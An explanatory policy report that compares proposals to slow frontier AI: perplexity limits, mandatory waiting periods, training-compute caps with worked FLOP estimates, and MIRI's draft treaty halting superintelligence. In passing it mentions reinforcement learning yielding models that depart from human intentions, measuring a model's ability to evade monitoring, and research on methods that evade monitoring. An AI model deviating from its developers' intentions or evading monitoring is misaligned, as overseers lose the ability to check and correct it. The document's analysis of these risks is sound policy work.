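*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, raises objections that are harder to fix. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply to OpenAI's. His first objection is that perplexity does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

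Kaplan also thinks a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as able. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z has infinite perplexity as soon as a Z appears, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to catch a company that had plausible technical reasons for changing its training objective.

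Kaplan's remaining objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections count heavily against using perplexity as the only measure, which Pachocki did not propose. He acknowledged that it ignores progress outside pretraining and wanted other measurements too. OpenAI's own record still supports the criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing pretrained models may already be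 good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome a perplexity limit as a first standard that companies could amend. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what worries Amodei, but METR's difficulties at Anthropic show how hard it is to measure.

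### How six weeks can become three days

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay applies to one pretraining run. Staff can still test new methods, improve existing models and use those models in their work, and the delayed run can use whatever they learn in the meantime.

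Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. As a simplified example, if the model would make research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set research back about two and a half days. The setback would be larger if the model sped up research much more, or if the company had also stopped its other research. Lifland thinks the project's estimate is slightly too low.

Waiting periods work better in the same model because they apply to every new system and keep developers from using the best one to build its successor. The group gives a median delay for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher and another for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

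| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A company that could use small upgrades immediately would lose less time. All these figures are uncertain. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the estimated number of days, because it depends mostly on whether a rule interrupts the feedback between models and research.

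If the estimates are roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would delay development by much less than the year or two he hopes to use for alignment. To gain that much time, the agency would have to extend the wait well beyond 90 days or combine it with other limits. Lifland supports the wait but would make it longer, and prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Such caps would apply without anyone having to decide whether a given model was safe. Amodei puts more weight on blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities, which would lead to the same disputes over evidence as mandatory testing.

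### Who would have to slow down

Anthropic's 14-day wait and its training delay bind only Anthropic, which can abandon them. OpenAI has also acted alone. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Such steps let companies practise slowing down, but competitors can use the time to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes industry leaders who increasingly expect to need a slowdown, though none can begin one without falling behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's first essay, quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

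A joint promise by several companies would reduce that problem. OpenAI's common limits could begin as such a promise, since Pachocki describes an industry standard. But Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

Legislation on Amodei's principles would bind every frontier company in the United States but none in China, so how long it could safely slow development would depend on the American lead. Amodei thinks that lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a mainly domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, and he disagrees. Lifland expects that learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years of slower development, and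 thinks the American lead is far shorter than that.

Only an agreement with China would bind the United States' main rival. Amodei's third step would seek one while keeping American export controls, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Neither has specified a pace for the two countries to follow. A shared waiting period would also be hard to verify, because it covers what a company does with a model internally. Embedded evaluators could observe this at Anthropic, but the United States would need similar access in China, and China would want it in the United States.

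The AI Futures Project has a more definite scheme, called Plan A. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI capability keep growing until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and then pause development until 2040. Pausing at that level would leave the world with extremely useful AI and give researchers time to learn how to build anything stronger safely. But it would also make cheating valuable, since a country that secretly continued development would start with expert-level AI to help it.

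The dates no longer fit the group's forecasts. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a deal in 2029 could come too late to control how its developer first used it. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he wants AI's benefits, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes companies can build it safely.

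### Should AI companies set the pace?

Many of these ideas come from people who run AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. In Karpf's view, the three steps in the September essay all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

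Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that if the AI industry funds evaluators at its own salary levels, they will depend on the companies they judge, and if they earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose accounts proved fraudulent.

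Amodei's reply on compulsion is fairly good. In his September essay, he had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and his November principles would put that duty into law and let officials block models. Who would pay the evaluators is still an open question. One way to keep the evaluators independent would be for a public agency to pay them from a levy on the companies.

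David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by supporting rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that does neither.

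Two of the essay's terms would be odd in a plan to protect Anthropic, because an industry seeking protection would normally want the opposite. In the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. After the dispute over Anthropic's leaked draft bill, though, the text of any new bill will be better evidence than the essay. Legislators could answer part of the charge by giving a public agency, rather than the companies, the power to set the waiting period and choose the measures of capability.

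## How would a cap on training compute work?

A compute cap prohibits any training run that uses more than an agreed number of operations. A developer can calculate how many operations a run will use before training starts, whereas waiting periods and perplexity limits depend on judging how capable a model is or watching what a company does with it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft in full. The draft uses compute as a proxy for capability because nobody can confidently predict capability before training. Frontier training also needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors have something physical to look for.

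Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, links more compute, power and data to consistently better performance. One exception is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

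### Counting the operations in a training run

The standard estimate for a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only that fraction.

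Suppose a company trains a model of 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that is a reasonable assumption. A thousand H100s would then perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second and finish in about 29 days.

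The example would cost about $1.4 million at about $2 per H100-hour. That price comes from Epoch AI's estimate that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train. The table applies the same assumptions to the figures in proposals and laws.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s | Approximate cost | What starts at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 42 minutes | $1,400 | Regulation in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty |
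| 10^22 | 7 hours | $14,000 | Monitoring in MIRI's draft |
| 10^23 | 3 days | $140,000 | MIRI's ban on further training of existing models; testing in Bilge's proposal |
| 10^24 | 29 days | $1.4 million | Prohibition in the 2023 treaty and MIRI's draft; testing in the proposal by Trager and others |
| 10^25 | 10 months | $14 million | The "pause button" paper's example of a ceiling; testing in PauseAI's proposal; extra duties in the EU |
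| 2.5 × 10^25 | 2 years | $35 million | Prohibition in Bilge's proposal |
| 10^26 | 8 years | $140 million | Disclosure duties in California |

### What MIRI's thresholds would cover

The 70-billion-parameter model is almost exactly at MIRI's prohibition threshold. Several well-known models exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

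The largest training runs far exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that the biggest pretraining runs of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, probably including the one for Anthropic's Mythos 5. He inferred this from hardware, not from any disclosure by Anthropic. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and at 40% utilisation could reach the limit in under half an hour.

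Developers using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to train a model would have to show the international authority their training code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 240 billion tokens would be large enough to fall under these rules. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

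A cap this low gives up one of the usual advantages of compute limits, because a great many organisations can spend $1.4 million on a training run, while few can spend $500 million. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose limiting the chips anyone may hold outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring line and two years to reach the prohibition line.

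The treaty would also have to define an operation. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. A developer could try to reduce its official total by training in 8-bit arithmetic and counting each operation as half a 16-bit one. MIRI's draft prevents this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

### From the 2023 treaty to the "pause button"

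The 10^24 limit is older than MIRI's draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, presented a text written with Akash Wasil that would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. It was stricter than MIRI's draft in that it banned possessing and using the prohibited systems as well as developing them. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, was already on sale, so governments that signed would have had to withdraw it.

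A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposed that the United States and Britain introduce national caps immediately. Under its plan, the first country to do so would draft the treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year of the Bletchley summit. No country adopted a cap, but MIRI's later draft has much the same structure, with a regulated band below a prohibited one.

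In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe mechanisms for carrying out a treaty, which they call a "Compute Pause Button". Their main addition is to build limits into the hardware, for example with chips that stop after a set number of operations or that need a licence to run. They also want governments to track chips from the factory onwards and control their sale. They acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready for use, particularly those that require new hardware.

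The paper doesn't commit to a threshold of its own, but it cites examples from other proposals, including 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. The cluster limit is high, equal to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below that limit could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about three days. Officials who checked only the largest clusters would therefore miss many smaller ones that could break the training cap.

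MIRI's 2025 limit of 10^24 allows more capable models than Miotti's identical limit from 2023. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model trained at the limit in 2025 would match one trained with nine times as much compute in 2023.

### How quickly would a fixed cap weaken?

Estimates of that yearly improvement vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement each year, close to the threefold rate that MIRI assumes. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) also tries to include the later stages of training. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold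 and fiftyfold.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a model trained at the cap of 10^24 FLOP will be as capable as one that would take 10^24 × g^t FLOP with today's methods.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 |
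| 3-fold (MIRI's assumption) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^29 |

Developers who kept to the cap could match a model on the scale of Grok 4 in just under six years at threefold, or in less than three years at tenfold.

The tenfold row may be too pessimistic about the cap, because a cap could slow the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new training methods in small experiments and found that some of the most important advances save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. It estimates that the move from an older type of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gains at the scale of 2023, measured logarithmically. If much of the measured progress came from using a few ideas on an ever larger scale, a cap would end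 that part of the progress.

But these experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion about larger models is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A cap would not prevent developers from improving their data.

A cap would slow development even as efficiency gains steadily weakened it. Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A cap at the present frontier would reduce that growth to threefold a year, and a cap at 10^24 FLOP would also cut the training compute of new models by a factor of at least 500.

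### What the count misses

Some methods raise a model's capability while adding little or nothing to the training compute counted toward the cap. In distillation, for example, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from and took 3% as much compute to train. If that ratio held for modern models, which is far from certain, a developer could distill a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP into one that complied with the cap.

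Distillation helps explain why catching up can be so much faster than advancing the frontier. Despite its title, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall estimate that the compute needed to match an existing model will fall about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to two hundredfold. Under a cap, developers could still train new models on the outputs of the strong models of 2026, so new models might approach that level quickly and then improve more slowly once there were no stronger models to learn from. That would be acceptable if the aim were to prevent superintelligence, but the cap would do less to prevent misuse, because many more people could build a model as capable as today's best and leave out the safeguards.

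A cap that counted only pretraining would miss the gains from reinforcement learning done afterward. Developers use it to train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, and on some benchmarks the first of these models were as large an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI. MIRI's draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, and sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. Its wording applies that limit to each run, so negotiators would need to decide whether several smaller runs on the same model count together. They would also need to decide whether to count the compute an existing model uses to write training data for a new one.

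A cap on training does not limit the compute used to run a finished model. If large training runs were illegal, companies could devote nearly all their chips to running many copies of a model together and letting each work for longer. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive. They treat this as a reason to agree on a cap early. That reason is stronger now than when they wrote, because AI agents already do a substantial share of the research at leading companies.

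Developers could also divide a run among several sites, which wouldn't reduce the number of operations but could make the run harder to find. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Those were large data centres. Combining many small sites would be much harder because of slow connections between them. If someone solved that problem, a hundred sites with 15 H100s each could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about three weeks. The draft would forbid this because it treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were working together.

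### Keeping a cap effective, and who would pay

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold at the regular reviews that most proposals include. To hold capability steady against a threefold yearly improvement, governments would have to reduce a cap of 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 after three years and 4 × 10^21 after five. A run at the five-year cap would cost about $6,000 at today's prices. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to less than one after three years.

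A falling cap would first affect university researchers, small companies and developers of open models. In an early survey of 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* found that almost half had downloadable weights, and that most of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft would allow such models with permission at first, but a falling cap would soon prohibit them. Companies would also find it hard to plan a product if the cap might drop before they had finished training the model.

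Governments would have to decide how far to lower the cap even though estimates of progress differ widely. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests. Whenever a model matched an earlier one with less compute, an expert panel would lower the cap accordingly, with a generous safety margin. This seems better than assuming a fixed rate of progress, and the supervised runs in MIRI's middle band would provide some of the evidence.

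The voting rules could still prevent a reduction. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical authority can change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep the cap where it was while algorithms improved. A stalemate would be much less dangerous if the cap fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to suspend the reduction.

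Governments could also add a capability trigger, so that a model with certain abilities would face restrictions even if it took little compute to train. This would catch an unexpectedly powerful small model, but usually only after someone had trained it. It would also extend testing to many developers who pose little risk, though a short screening test could spare most of them the full examination. Al Ramiah and colleagues would not use capability tests as the main trigger, because they can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

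Exemptions would reduce the burden on legitimate users. MIRI's draft lets the authority approve runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Such an exemption is fairly easy to apply to a model that only reads X-rays, but harder to apply to a medical assistant built on a general language model, which could have many of the abilities that the cap is meant to prevent.

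If training efficiency improved only threefold a year, regular reductions and screening tests might be enough for a cap lasting two or three years. If it improved tenfold a year, the threshold for prohibiting training runs would have to fall to the current threshold for monitoring them within two years. MIRI wants an agreement that could last for decades, and over that time even the slower rate would eventually require the cap to cover ordinary computers. Its draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, although Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

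## What would an agreement not to build AGI or superintelligence contain?

An agreement not to build superintelligence has to cover every method that might produce it, whereas a compute cap leaves developers free to build whatever they can below the limit. MIRI's draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, attempts this in fifteen articles. The first commits each member state not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and not to allow work that materially advances toward it. The draft doesn't prohibit AGI by name, but Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

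### Why stop early, and for so long?

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog. The driver can't see how close the edge is, so the safe choice is to brake early. Similarly, nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and if AI systems began to improve their successors quickly, people might have little time to react.

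MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier paper by the same team, recommended that states first build the legal and technical means to stop, which it called an "Off Switch", and halt at some later point. The 2025 draft would instead impose the halt as soon as it took effect.

The halt could last decades, because nobody knows how hard it will be to align a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Leaders could end the halt early if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. They would probably also want years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and extreme concentrations of power.

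AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work because early AGIs may not be good enough researchers, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with the job. Agents now complete a large share of the research tasks companies give them, so the concern about ability is weaker than it was in 2025. The concern about trust is just as strong, since METR still gave little weight to Anthropic's alignment training when it judged the company's models to be low-risk.

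The argument depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt, and that many experts put the risk at around that level. In a 2023 survey they cite, a minority of respondents from top AI conferences (38%) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

### A coalition led by two rivals

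Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The draft agreement therefore puts these two countries in charge and tries to bring in all other countries.

They would form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, supervise permitted training and decide which research to restrict. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could admit other countries or invite them to its discussions. Countries outside it could only recommend amendments, which would need the Council's agreement to take effect. A small Council should be able to respond faster to new technology.

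Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status makes it hard to include in an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear law. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### What would become illegal, and what would not

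The restrictions on training are the compute limits already described. The table shows how they fit with the rest of the draft.

| Activity | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Legal, with monitoring of all but the smallest clusters of chips |
| Training new general-purpose models | Unrestricted for small runs, supervised for medium ones, illegal for large ones |
| Training specialised systems, such as self-driving software | Legal; the technical body can exempt large runs from the cap |
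| Making AI chips and selling them to other members | Legal with tracking, though the Council may limit yearly production |
| Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate models | Legal |
| Research on better training methods for general-purpose AI | Controlled or prohibited |
| Research on training methods that could evade monitoring | Controlled or prohibited |
| Research on faster AI chips, and on better ways to make them | Controlled or prohibited |

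Controlled research could continue if the researchers' government monitored it and gave the technical body access to it. Nobody could carry out prohibited research, and members would have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

Steady improvements in algorithms would weaken a compute cap, but Scher and colleagues are especially worried about sudden ones. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention could arrive with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might also need so few specialised chips that controls on them would do little to stop it. The restriction on chip research is also meant to keep secret data centres from becoming easier to hide, since more efficient chips use less electricity.

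Little would change at first for most people who use AI. Companies could keep offering the models they already had. Private owners would keep their chips, although some would have to move small clusters into monitored data centres and connect to them remotely.

This permission to run existing models relied on a judgement from August 2025 that they couldn't do much to advance AI research. The AI agents now working at leading companies have made that judgement out of date. If states signed the draft now, a country could obey the training cap while thousands of copies of a 2026 model searched for better algorithms. The research ban would make this illegal, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to find out what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

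### States that stay outside

A country that refused to join could keep developing AI after its competitors had stopped. It might also attract their best researchers, and its companies could undercut firms that had to pay for compliance. MIRI's main answer is to deny such countries chips. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If these countries and China were all in the coalition, an outsider could hardly build a modern chip industry, and the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete.

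Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members. They would gain access to the coalition's computing power, and poorer members would get technical help and have some of their costs paid. The research restrictions would still apply to people who moved abroad, so a researcher who left to do prohibited work would risk arrest. The coalition would fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, making those developers more expensive for outsiders to hire. The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, force against a country that still tried to build superintelligence.

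This seems a fairly good answer for countries with few chips. It works much less well for countries that already own many, and MIRI accepts that including them is vital. China matters most because it is building its own supply chain, so a coalition without it would be much less able to deny chips to anyone else. Researchers outside the coalition could also develop better algorithms until a small stock of chips was enough, though MIRI thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

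### Reaching the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues outline six stages, which they describe as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation. In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. In stage two, officials set up secure lines of communication, and the two countries exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and the data centres behind them. The countries also notify each other of major training runs.

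In the third stage, they negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world solves the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence safely.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came. But dangerous AI might arrive before the later stages do, since the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Scher points out that a government expecting inspectors in a year could use the time to build a secret data centre. A country could reduce both problems by declaring all its chips in the first stage, instead of making only the limited declarations the draft requires.

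The larger obstacle is that neither the United States nor China wants the agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, the two governments were not concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In their conference paper of July 2026, they still say that the political will does not exist. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change leaders' minds. MIRI's argument is a good reason to have a draft ready, but it doesn't show how likely a government is to use one.

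### The costs that Scher and colleagues accept

Under the draft, the world would give up any benefits that more capable AI might have brought, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. Scher compares this with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, and Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the market for those chemicals was.

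The United States would also give up its lead in AI. This makes the draft less attractive to the United States than to China, which would have to stop while behind but would gain an equal vote over the technology. Both countries would risk exposing military and commercial secrets to inspectors. Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse the powers the draft gives it over chips and researchers. They think the agreement is worth making despite these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

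### A shorter demand, and a single laboratory

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks, in a single sentence, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). One count on the statement's website lists 71,390 signatures, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015.

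Such a short text can attract people who agree on little else. Its first signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. But they may not all want the same policy. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the AI researcher Stuart Russell says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to put the statement into practice, but it would stop much more than Russell's words suggest.

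The statement doesn't say who would decide whether its conditions had been met, or whether approval in one country would be enough. But its second condition would keep superintelligence illegal if the public didn't want it, even after scientists agreed that it was safe. MIRI's draft has no such condition and would leave the decision to the Council.

Americans seem to support a prohibition, at least when pollsters ask about superintelligence. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, but someone who wants regulation may still want to win the race.

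More recent polls had similar results. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. In October, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. These results are compatible if people think of superintelligence as far beyond today's AI. MIRI's draft would stop new models that fall well short of superintelligence, so fewer people may support the draft than support the statement.

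In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a different arrangement, in which only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) could develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly fund it, keep it highly secure, share its benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Companies could still build narrow systems. The proposal did not address whether governments would agree to it.

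A shared laboratory would give states a reason to join, and its researchers could study new models instead of ageing ones. With no rivals, it could also pause when a test result was worrying. Scher and colleagues reject joint development for now because an international body knows no better than a company how to align a superintelligence. They suggest a monitored global project only as a possible condition for ending the halt. If alignment is as hard as they think, it is safer to halt before starting a joint project.

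### Can a treaty define what it forbids?

The Future of Life Institute uses two definitions of superintelligence. Its statement refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release refers to "most" of them. A model that beat everyone at two-thirds of these tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the press release's definition. Existing models are similarly uneven. They can produce new mathematics but still fail at most complex coding tasks on the software that runs them.

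AGI would be even harder to prohibit by name. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the Sanders and Casar bill, says that OpenAI's president has already declared the start of the AGI era. A treaty that prohibited AGI could therefore begin with an argument about whether companies already had it. The petition cites a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late. His reply is a good one for a national law, where an independent regulator and courts can settle disputes, but it helps less with a treaty whose experts answer to two rival governments.

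MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits on training runs without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This largely solves the testing problem for training, because an inspector only has to show that the run was too large. The presumption will sometimes apply to a harmless project, but the developer can ask for an exemption before training.

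The presumption doesn't cover research, where the same problem arises. The draft restricts improvements that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of "general-purpose" systems, and both terms need interpretation. Its definition of AI is also very broad. Scher and colleagues admit that it might cover a spellchecker, but they fear that researchers would get around a narrower definition by inventing a new kind of AI. Since researchers could go to prison for violating the restrictions, the technical body would need to publish clear examples and, as the draft already provides, answer questions before an experiment begins.

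### Can states restrict AI research without harming other science?

Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, even if they had to be fairly broad within it. That seems plausible for research on specific uses of AI, which the draft allows and encourages, but much less so for chips. The draft restricts advances in making AI chips, and Scher and colleagues note that some of the same processes produce smartphone chips. Banning improvements to those processes could slow progress in phones and scientific computers too. Negotiators could limit the damage by restricting only the features that set AI chips apart, such as their large amounts of fast memory, but AI chips would then keep improving along with all other chips.

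The restrictions could also affect the alignment research that the halt is meant to allow. A better way of training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more capable. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, but it doesn't say how to treat a method that does both. Researchers would also have to work mostly with models that already existed when the halt began. They would learn far more from the models of late 2026 than from those of 2023, which Amodei thought too weak to be of much use for alignment research.

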